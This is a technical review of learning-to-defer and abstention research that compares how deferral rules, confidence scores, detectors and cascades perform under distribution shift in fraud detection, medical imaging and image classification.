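The conformal filter does better than density-softmax because density-softmax never puts the classifier's chance of being right below 50%, even on unfamiliar alerts. Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time on unfamiliar alerts, a gain of 30 points over the classifier. On a familiar alert where the analyst would be right 95% of the time and the classifier 60%, the gain is 35 points, so the optimizer gives the analyst's slot to the familiar alert. The conformal filter prevents this. Pearson and colleagues suggest letting the classifier's estimated accuracy fall toward zero on unfamiliar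 alerts, which would make density-softmax behave more like the filter.

### Whether the analysts saw the noise

All of these results depend on humans being better than the classifier on noisy alerts, as Pearson and colleagues intended. They write that noise and drift affect the classifier more than the experts, but they do not state whether they calculated the simulated analysts' errors from the original features or the noisy ones.

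If the analysts saw the original features, the noise affected only the classifier, and the analysts' advantage came entirely from the experiment's design. This does happen in practice, for instance when a software fault corrupts the classifier's data feed but the analyst still has the original application form. But this kind of shift favors deferral, and rules that send unfamiliar alerts to humans benefit from it most.

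The analysts' advantage would be largely built into the simulation even if they saw the noisy features, because each simulated decision starts from the correct label. If an analyst misses 20% of frauds on average, scrambling the features would make some frauds more likely to be missed and others less likely, but the average would probably stay near 20%. The classifier relies only on the features, so scrambling them can reduce it to guessing. A real analyst would have much the same problem, unless they could phone the applicant or consult other records.

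The models that predict whether an analyst will be right became less accurate when the numerical features were noisy. This is only weak evidence that the analysts' errors still followed the original features, because accuracy could also have fallen if the analysts saw the noise. To predict whether an analyst will be right, a model has to estimate whether the application is fraudulent, and noise makes that harder.

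The human advantage also explains why rejection learning gained nothing from extra slots. The researchers had matched the analysts to the classifier on ordinary alerts, so once the noisy alerts had gone to humans, sending more alerts without regard to each analyst's strengths helped little. The costs therefore measure how well each rule identifies the altered alerts more than how well it predicts who would do better on them.

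### A detector for decisions with rewards

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, also send unfamiliar cases to humans, but for decisions that have no single correct label. A lender, for example, chooses an interest rate for each applicant and later sees the profit or loss. The records show only what happened at the rate the loan officer offered, so a missed deferral is harder to identify than in fraud detection.

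Their system jointly trains a policy, which chooses an action for each case, and a router, which decides whether the policy or a human acts. The basic method learns from past human decisions using inverse propensity weighting. If loan officers offered a certain kind of applicant a 10% rate one time in five, each such record counts five times, to stand in for similar applicants who received other offers. If officers always offered these applicants the same rate, the records contain no evidence about other rates.

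This weighting corrects for the officers' choices, but not for a change in who applies. Gao and colleagues point out that the router was trained on few of the new kinds of case, so it has the same sparse-data problem as an ordinary rejector. They address this with a separate out-of-distribution detector, which sends unfamiliar cases to a human regardless of the expected rewards.

They use two kinds of detector, both trained only on ordinary past cases. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training cases and treats anything outside as unfamiliar. Deep one-class classification trains a neural network to place the training cases close together, then measures how far a new case lies from them. Unlike the conformal filter, neither needs the cases sorted by label, so both suit data without correct labels.

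Gao and colleagues tested their methods on real human responses and on partly simulated data. They report that the extensions, including the one for covariate shift, made the human-AI team more robust. This supports the main idea behind the conformal filter in a different kind of task and with joint training. But comparing a system with and without a detector does not show whether the router alone had become worse than random deferral, because the detector could help simply by sending more cases to humans who are good at them.

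Some other methods for shifted data train the policy to do well on the worst distribution close to the training data, which requires an assumption about how far the data might move. Others reweight past cases to resemble the new ones, which requires information about the new cases. The detector needs neither, but it relies on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the algorithm does. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which people outperformed algorithms at pricing quotes with unique characteristics, which supports that assumption for one kind of unfamiliar case.

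A detector also responds only to how unusual a case is, so it needlessly sends humans some unusual cases that are easy for the algorithm. If a shift only makes a familiar but difficult kind of applicant more common, no single application looks unusual. The detector then passes them all to the router, and the system depends on the router's estimates.

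## Indirect evidence from trained abstention and model cascades

Two related designs involve no human, so researchers can test them on many datasets without collecting or simulating human answers. One is a classifier trained to abstain, which can decline cases, and the other is a cascade, which passes a small model's hard cases to a larger model. In a broad test of abstention, methods that learned when to abstain did no better overall than using the classifier's ordinary confidence, and one of them got much worse under some shifts. Trained rules did better in cascades, but probably because their training data resembled the test data.

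### Why these designs bear on deferral

An abstaining classifier incurs the same penalty, c, for every case it declines, which amounts to deferring to a human who is equally likely to err on every case. Both learned methods in the AIROGS comparison used a fixed penalty, so in effect they were trained to abstain.

In a cascade, the larger model's accuracy can vary from case to case, as a human's does. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that Mozannar and Sontag's theory covers a cascade of two models, with the larger one as the expert. The best rule has the same form as with a human, but c is now the cost of running the larger model. Tests of cascades therefore show whether a rule detects both the classifier's errors and the expert's, while tests of abstention cover only the classifier's.

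### The risk-coverage measure

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare many ways of detecting a classifier's errors. It scores each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate on the kept cases averaged over every possible coverage, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier labels five images, and a rule ranks them by the classifier's confidence, highest first. The rule first keeps only the top image, then the top two, and so on up to all five.

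| Errors among the five images | Position of the errors in the order | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fifth | 4% |
| One | Third | 15.7% |
| One | First | 45.7% |
| Two | Fourth and fifth | 13% |

With one error and a random order, the AURC would average 20%, the same as the classifier's error rate. The table also shows that a classifier with two errors can have a lower AURC than one with a single error if its rule orders the images better. When the AURC rises after a shift, the cause may be a weaker classifier, a worse order or both.

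Jaeger and colleagues chose this measure because some methods change the classifier as well as how cases are ranked by confidence. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to predict how much probability the classifier gave to the correct label. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than a softmax score averaged over dropout passes. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets.

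### The datasets and shifts

FD-Shifts uses six datasets: animal photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), tissue images from several hospitals (CAMELYON), everyday objects in 13 broad categories (BREEDS), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and house numbers (SVHN). It includes three kinds of shift:

- Corruption shift adds 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.
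- Sub-class shift keeps the labels but brings in new varieties of each category. A classifier that tells apes from bears might face species of ape that were absent from its training data. New hospitals and new camera locations also count as sub-class shifts.
- New-class shift adds images that fit none of the labels, so the classifier cannot be right about them. They come either from categories left out of training or from a different dataset.

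Corruptions and new sub-classes are closer to the retinal and hospital tests because the correct answer is still one of the labels the classifier knows. The results for new classes are harder to compare with the rest because the researchers removed the classifier's errors on familiar images from that calculation, and because the AURC also depends on how many test images belong to new classes.

The comparison below covers three scores. The baseline is softmax confidence, the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. ConfidNet learns its score after the classifier is trained, as in two-stage training. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier and the abstention score together, using a loss from portfolio theory. Its score is the amount the network holds in reserve instead of betting on a label.

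### Learned scores under each shift

The table lists the AURC on ordinary test images first, then under sub-class shift. All results are averages over several training runs of convolutional networks.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 6.2% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 14.4% | 10.1% → 8.9% |
| BREEDS | 0.8% → 17.5% | 0.8% → 17.6% | 1.1% → 18.5% |
| CAMELYON | 1.0% → 14.3% | 0.5% → 13.2% | 0.4% → 21.8% |
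| CIFAR-100 | 7.0% → 23.0% | 7.3% → 23.2% | 9.0% → 37.6% |

ConfidNet did not degrade more than softmax confidence when the sub-classes changed. It was much worse than softmax confidence on iWildCam, but it already trailed on ordinary images. On CAMELYON it kept a small lead. These results count against the idea that every learned score is especially fragile.

Deep Gamblers did worse than softmax confidence on all four shifted datasets. On CIFAR-100, the gap grew from 2 points to almost 15 under shift. Jaeger and colleagues also ignored the reserve and used the softmax confidence of networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss, averaged over dropout passes. The AURC under shift was then 21.6%, compared with 21.7% for an ordinary network with dropout, so the network itself does not seem to be at fault. The learned abstention score probably ranked the images poorly, which is the kind of failure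 that critics of learned deferral predict.

On CAMELYON, Deep Gamblers was the best of the three on familiar data and the worst on shifted data. Here, though, the networks trained with its loss did badly under shift with either score. Their softmax confidence gave an AURC of 27.3%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary networks with dropout. Training to abstain may have weakened the classifier at new hospitals, but results on this dataset are also unusually unstable, so the researchers ran the convolutional networks ten times instead of the usual five. In a vision transformer, dropout raised the AURC under shift from 6.3% to 30.4%, although both versions were below 0.01% on familiar data. A change in training that makes no visible difference on familiar images can therefore greatly affect results on unfamiliar ones, whether or not the network learns to abstain.

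Under corruption, the learned scores did about as well as softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, both ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers had an AURC of 8.9%, against 9.3% for softmax. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had 29.0% and softmax 28.9%. Softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes did better than any of these, with 8.1% on CIFAR-10 and 26.9% on CIFAR-100.

The results for new classes depended on how much the new images differed from the training images. Deep Gamblers did slightly better than softmax confidence in all seven tests with images from an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of everyday photographs. It did worse in three of the four tests where the new classes resembled the old ones. ConfidNet had no consistent advantage in either group. Deep Gamblers was therefore most useful for images clearly unrelated to the training data, and such images are probably not the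 main problem when a hospital buys a new camera.

Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of shifts. The convolutional networks they tested were small by 2022 standards, but the baselines also did best or nearly best with vision transformers, except on new classes.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

The benchmark also included the Mahalanobis distance, a score for how unusual an image is. It measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images, and it resembles the density estimates in the fraud experiments. The table compares it with softmax confidence in vision transformers under the shifts that keep the labels.

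| Shifted test | Softmax confidence, AURC | Mahalanobis distance, AURC |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new sub-classes | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CAMELYON, new sub-classes | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, new sub-classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corruption | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, corruption | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The distance did worse in every row, although it was better at detecting some new classes. On house numbers with digits left out of training, for example, its AURC was 12.4%, compared with 14.7% for softmax confidence. Rules that defer unusual cases did well in the fraud experiments when strong noise left the classifier guessing, but they may do less well when the classifier still gets most of the unfamiliar cases right.

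Rounding can also distort comparisons with softmax confidence. When a network assigns many images probabilities very close to 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and softmax confidence can no longer rank those images. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the probability that a random right answer outranked a random wrong one was 95% with 64-bit arithmetic but 86% with 32-bit. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for their results. A study that does not guard against this rounding may make a learned rule look better than it is.

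### Medical images

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, ran a similar comparison on four biomedical tasks with a range of shifts. A silent failure is a wrong answer given without warning. In a deferral system, this is a case that the classifier keeps and gets wrong. None of the scores they compared reliably prevented such failures. They concluded that researchers first need to understand what in the data causes the failures, and built a visual tool for examining them.

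In an earlier study, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared confidence scores on medical images and found that no advanced score consistently beat the softmax baseline across datasets. They used the same classifier for every score where possible, so the result mostly reflects how well each score ordered the cases. The two studies support different conclusions: softmax confidence is hard to beat, but after a shift even the best available score may leave many wrong answers with the classifier.

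### When confidence fails in a cascade

Jitkrittum and colleagues argue for trained rules. A confidence rule uses only the smaller model's confidence to decide which cases to pass on. It is the best possible rule if the larger model is equally accurate on every case, because passing on a case then gains most where the smaller model is weakest. If the larger model's accuracy varies, the rule can pass on the wrong cases. Suppose the smaller model is right on 60% of one kind of image and 65% of another, while the larger model is right on 65% and 85%. The confidence rule passes on the first kind first, for a gain of 5 points, although passing on the second kind would gain 20.

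In their clearest example, the larger model specializes in dogs. The smaller model was trained on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while the larger one was trained on every dog image but only a small fraction of the others. The confidence rule sent the larger model difficult images that did not show dogs, on which it did even worse than the smaller model. The melanoma example has the same structure, with the doctor in place of the larger model.

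A second experiment gave random labels to the training images of some categories. Both models had close to chance accuracy on those categories, so passing the images to the larger model used more computation without improving accuracy. The confidence rule still passed them on because the smaller model had low confidence in its predictions for them.

The trained rules use a small network whose only inputs are the smaller model's ten highest probabilities, their overall entropy and the predicted label. Diff-01, the most successful rule under shift, learns to predict the score that Palomba and colleagues use to evaluate deferral, with the larger model in the human's place. It then sends the images with the highest predicted scores to the larger model.

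### A shift in how common each label is

For the shift experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on versions of CIFAR-100 in which some categories were rare. Common categories had 500 training images each and rare ones had 50. In the most uneven version, 75 of the 100 categories were rare. These rare categories made up 23% of training images but 75% of test images, because the test set had the same number of images from every category.

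This shift also changes the probability of a label given an image, so it is not covariate shift. Suppose an image fits a common category and a rare one equally well. If the common label is ten times as likely in the training data, a well-trained model choosing between the two gives it a probability of about 91%. On the test set the two labels are equally likely, so the model is right only half the time on such images. A confidence rule would still keep them because the model's confidence is high.

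When every category had the same number of training images, the trained rules did little or no better than confidence. Their advantage became clearer as more categories became rare, especially for Diff-01. The larger model did better on rare categories, and Diff-01 learned to pass those images to it. The researchers plot these results as curves but don't state the size of the gain.

The trained rule may have succeeded because of its training data. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted it on a separate set of 5,000 images but do not state how many came from each category. Soen and colleagues, who write that they followed the same procedure, used 50 images from each of the 100 categories. If the earlier set was also balanced, the rule was trained on the same mix of labels as in the test, and only the two classifiers faced a shift. The confidence rule was not fitted to these images, so the experiment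 does not show that a trained rule performs better on kinds of data it was not trained on.

The density-ratio method of Soen and colleagues has the same limitation, because its deferral rule learned from clean images like those in the test. To train the rule, they give each image two weights, one for keeping it, which is larger when the smaller model does well, and one for passing it on, which is larger when the expert model does well. In a simple version that counts only right and wrong answers, the setting from their main tests gives a model a weight of 1 if it is right and about 0.14 if it is wrong. The network then learns a single score from the balance of the two weights, and the user can choose any deferral rate afterwards without retraining it.

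On Soen and colleagues' corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, the rule came first or second and consistently beat the confidence rule. Diff-01 did better with rare categories on CIFAR-100 but failed badly when the larger model specialized in tumor tissue. The confidence rule did extremely badly when the larger model specialized in certain skin lesions. Soen and colleagues warn that performance could drop substantially if the images used to train the rule did not match the test images.

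A trained rule can fail even when the training and test data match. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained the dog specialist on 8% of the non-dog training images as well, which made its strengths harder to predict. Diff-01 fitted its 10,000 training images well but failed on the test images, although its network had only two small hidden layers. Jitkrittum and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a small language model's confidence identified cases where it was wrong and a larger model was right. Their own experiments cover only images, so the weaknesses of confidence they found may not appear in every cascade.

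### What carries over to human deferral

The abstention results carry over most directly to systems with a fixed penalty for deferring. They also matter for expert-aware systems, which must estimate the classifier's chance of error to compare it with the human's. If that estimate is wrong on unfamiliar images, information about the human's strengths will not fully correct it. But the AURC, like other measures of accuracy on kept cases, does not measure the benefit of that information.

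The cascade results are weaker evidence of how large the loss would be with a human. In the experiment with rare categories, both models had learned from the same uneven data, so they shared some of its gaps. A radiologist may recognize a disease that was rare in the classifier's training data, and then a classifier that kept those images instead of deferring them would lose more accuracy than the cascade did. The radiologist may also have gaps that a second neural network would not.

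The remedy is also harder to apply with people. Collecting a radiologist's readings of 5,000 images from a new site would take a great deal of work, whereas a larger model needs only computing time to classify them. The rule also needs the correct diagnosis for each image. A hospital could more easily restore its planned deferral rate by adjusting a confidence threshold, which requires no diagnoses, but this would leave the ranking of the cases unchanged. Retraining the rule on a few hundred readings would risk the same overfitting that Jitkrittum and colleagues saw with 10,000 images.

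## What the experiments assume about the human who receives the cases

Counting missed deferrals on shifted data requires the human's answers to the shifted cases. Many of the experiments have no human answers, and most of the others simulate them.

| Source of the human answers | Tests under shift | What researchers can count |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corrupted AIROGS photographs; thyroid scans and retinal photographs from new sites | Needless deferrals, and an upper limit on missed deferrals |
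| Simulated expert | X-rays with parts erased; prostate scans; fraud alerts | Both, but the counts depend on the simulation |
| Real readers | Ovarian scans; Chákṣu photographs | Both, if the readers saw the shifted images |

The condition in the last row matters because a dataset's human answers may not apply to shifted images. CIFAR-10H, for example, contains people's answers to the original photographs. If a researcher adds noise to the photographs but reuses those answers, the experiment compares a classifier working from noisy images with people who saw clean ones.

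### Simulated experts who are unaffected by the damage

A simulated expert usually has the same advantage. Suppose a system defers 40% of a set of noisy images, and the classifier would have been right on half of those. The gain over using the classifier alone depends on what the noise does to the human:

- A simulated expert who is still right 90% of the time: 0.4 × (90 − 50) = 16 points.
- A reader whose accuracy drops to 65% on the noisy images: 0.4 × (65 − 50) = 6 points.

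The rejector made the same choices in both cases, so the other 10 points come from the simulation. Simulating an expert who is immune to the noise makes deferral look more valuable, but it also makes the rejector look worse by raising the number of missed deferrals. If the classifier kept 100 other images and got them all wrong, about 90 would be missed deferrals with the simulated expert and about 65 with the reader.

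Mozannar and Sontag simulated an extreme case, a CIFAR-10 expert that is always right on the first k of the ten categories and guesses at random on the rest. With k = 5, it is right 55% of the time however damaged the images are. The rejector has to identify an image's category to predict whether this expert is reliable on it, so noise that hides the category from the classifier also hides it from the rejector. A real expert's strengths may depend on something else, such as how unusual the image looks. The simulated fraud analysts are also largely protected from noise.

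### Ophthalmologists' answers on Chákṣu

Chákṣu includes glaucoma decisions from five ophthalmologists, so real human answers exist for the new-camera photographs on which Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral. Zhan (2026) used these answers in *MPD²-Router*. Zhan trained a classifier only on REFUGE, a Chinese set of retinal photographs, and kept it fixed. A separate router then decided whether to defer each image and to which expert. Its inputs included the classifier's output, scores for image quality and unfamiliarity, and two measurements of the optic disc.

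The classifier was 88% accurate on REFUGE and 73% accurate on Chákṣu. The counts below cover the 336 Chákṣu test images and were calculated from Zhan's published rates.

| | Kept by the classifier | Deferred to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 171 | 165 |
| Images the classifier gets wrong | 3 | 87 |
| Images with glaucoma | 3 | 48 |

There were at most 3 missed deferrals and 78 needless ones. Random deferral of 165 images would have caught only about 44 of the 90 errors, so the router did much better than chance. But Zhan had trained the router, unlike the classifier, on 686 other Chákṣu images with the doctors' answers, so the result does not show how well a rejector works on images from a camera absent from its training data.

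The classifier alone missed 4 of the 51 glaucoma cases and raised 86 false alarms. The full system raised 6 false alarms but missed 8 cases. Doctors made five of those eight misses, and the classifier had labeled at least four of the five correctly. Deferring those cases was needless and replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which could not happen if the expert were always right.

The doctors were right on 93% of the deferred images, but this figure may overstate their accuracy. Zhan mentions diagnoses separate from the doctors' decisions for the other two datasets, but only the five doctors' decisions for Chákṣu. If the correct answer is their majority vote, each doctor was graded partly against their own decision. The counts also come from a single run, in which the system's accuracy across all three datasets was 96.0%, compared with an average of 94.7% over ten runs.

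The experts for the other two datasets are simulated. For ORIGA, a set from Singapore, Zhan copied the expert answers given to similar-looking images with the same diagnosis in REFUGE and Chákṣu. Deferral raised accuracy on ORIGA from 49% to 93%, but nothing in the ORIGA photographs could have confused these experts. Zhan also reports that the experts' errors stayed fairly stable as the classifier became less reliable on the images. The simulation probably accounts for part of that stability.

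### Gains from routing vary without any shift

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested two-stage learning to defer on Collab-CXR, a dataset of 324 chest X-rays with readings from up to ten radiologists. Different radiologists read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled the readings into a single artificial reader. For each of 14 conditions, the rejector chose between the AI's answer and the pooled reader's. In a second version, it could also choose the answers radiologists gave after seeing the AI's suggestions.

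The test was repeated on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The last two columns give the accuracy of the best of several rejector designs, so these figures are probably a little too high.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Learning to defer | With the AI-guided option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
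| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone. A rejector that never deferred would get the same score, and Sun and colleagues do not report how often this version deferred. They suspect it overfitted the small dataset. On CheXpert, the system beat the AI by 4 points, and on VinDr-CXR it beat the radiologists by 1.3 points.

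Collab-CXR is the only one of the three datasets with real answers from both radiologists and an AI. CheXpert and VinDr-CXR have real radiologists' answers, but the researchers simulated the AI by flipping correct labels at a rate set for each condition. The simulated AI was therefore equally likely to err on every X-ray assessed for the same condition, so the 4-point gain is weak evidence about whether a rejector can recognize difficult images.

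Even on Collab-CXR, a rejector that received only the name of the condition reached 97.5% accuracy with the guided option. Adding ordinary image features lowered this to 94.4%. The name-only rejector had learned which option to choose for each condition. Since it received no image, it would make the same choices with a new scanner, even if the AI had become much worse at some conditions.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested a separate rejector on each of three datasets, and used a fourth only to prepare the image network. The study therefore did not measure routing under shift, but its results affect how to interpret tests that did. Even with training and test data from the same source, the gain from routing ranged from 0 to 4 points. If a system gained 4 points at one hospital and a separately trained system gained nothing at another, the difference could have arisen without any shift.

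### When the human receives mostly one class

All of these calculations assume that a person would answer a given case the same way regardless of which other cases the system sent. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true.

The first analysis compared which cases three deferral methods send to a human. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, a jointly trained system deferred 38% of the pneumothorax cases and a threshold on the classifier's confidence deferred 48%.

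With three other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues made one class rarer in the training data only, so the labels' frequencies differed between training and test. In the galaxy photographs, that class's share of the images deferred by the jointly trained system rose from 51% to 90%. Deferring more of the rare class may be sensible, but they do not report how many of those images the classifier would have got wrong, so the deferrals could have been useful or needless.

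The researchers then ran an experiment with 226 online participants. Each participant saw 150 galaxies that the jointly trained system had deferred and labeled each one smooth or not smooth, without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers varied only the mix of galaxies. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the overall averages.

| Mix of photographs | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on other galaxies | Overall accuracy |
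|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Participants did worse on whichever class was common and better on the rare one. The statistical test found no effect of the class mix on its own, but a very clear effect on which class people got wrong. Accuracy averaged equally over the two classes was 74% with mostly smooth galaxies and 75% with an even mix. But when most galaxies were smooth, most cases came from the class people did worse on, so overall accuracy was about ten points lower.

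Participants seem to have expected a more even split. Those who saw 90% smooth galaxies called only about 57% of the photographs smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people came to doubt long runs of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. In the uneven groups, participants who switched answers after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. This is weak support for the explanation. Long runs are mostly of the common answer, so a switch after one is usually to the rare answer, which is usually wrong in an uneven set.

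The participants were not experts, and nobody told them what mix of cases to expect. A radiologist who knows how the system selects cases might adjust. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people about the selection.

The two-stage method that deferred mainly glaucoma images on AIROGS could create this kind of uneven mix, but only at a low deferral rate. About 3% of AIROGS images show glaucoma, so if a system deferred all of them, they would make up half of the doctor's cases at a 6% deferral rate and 15% at a 20% rate. When a disease is rare, deferring too many positives usually gives the doctor a more even mix than an ordinary screening list would.

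It is unclear how a higher share of glaucoma cases would affect a doctor's accuracy. If doctors behaved like the galaxy participants, they would miss a larger share of the glaucoma cases as these became more common, and raise fewer false alarms. But Pesenti and colleagues cite research on airport screening and mammography in which people missed targets more often when targets were rare. Even real doctors' answers may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases if they gave those answers while reading an ordinary list. In Zhan's test, 15% of the Chákṣu images showed glaucoma, compared with 29% of those the router deferred, and the doctors had not read the deferred images as a separate set.

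### Changes in the human instead of the images

A trained rejector can also send the wrong cases when the human changes but the images don't. If a radiologist is tired, for example, the rejector needs a new estimate of her errors, whereas a new camera calls for a better estimate of the classifier's errors. A new hospital may have both a new scanner and new readers, so a drop in system accuracy there does not show which change caused it.

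Mou and colleagues studied what happens when only the human changes. Their rejector uses the expert's recent record, which it can observe only on deferred cases. On CIFAR-10, they simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell during a session as that of three real annotators had. The new rejector raised system accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over one that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

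Most of the improvement came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but a system that rarely defers receives little feedback and may not detect that a tired expert has recovered.

A system may also have to work with an expert whose answers were not in its training data. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that methods designed for new experts performed poorly when those experts behaved differently from the ones in training. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) traces the problem to rejectors that tie their policy to particular labels. For example, if every radiologist in the training data was good at fractures, such a rejector might keep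 sending fractures to a new radiologist who is good at pneumonia instead.

The proposed remedy estimates the new expert's skill at each label from a few example answers. It then gives the rejector the model's confidence in its top answer and the expert's estimated skill at that label, but not the label itself. This improved results with unseen experts, including experts unlike those in training, on medical images and on photographs with real annotators' answers. "Out-of-distribution" in this work describes the experts, not the images, so these gains are not evidence that the rejector would work on images from a new camera.
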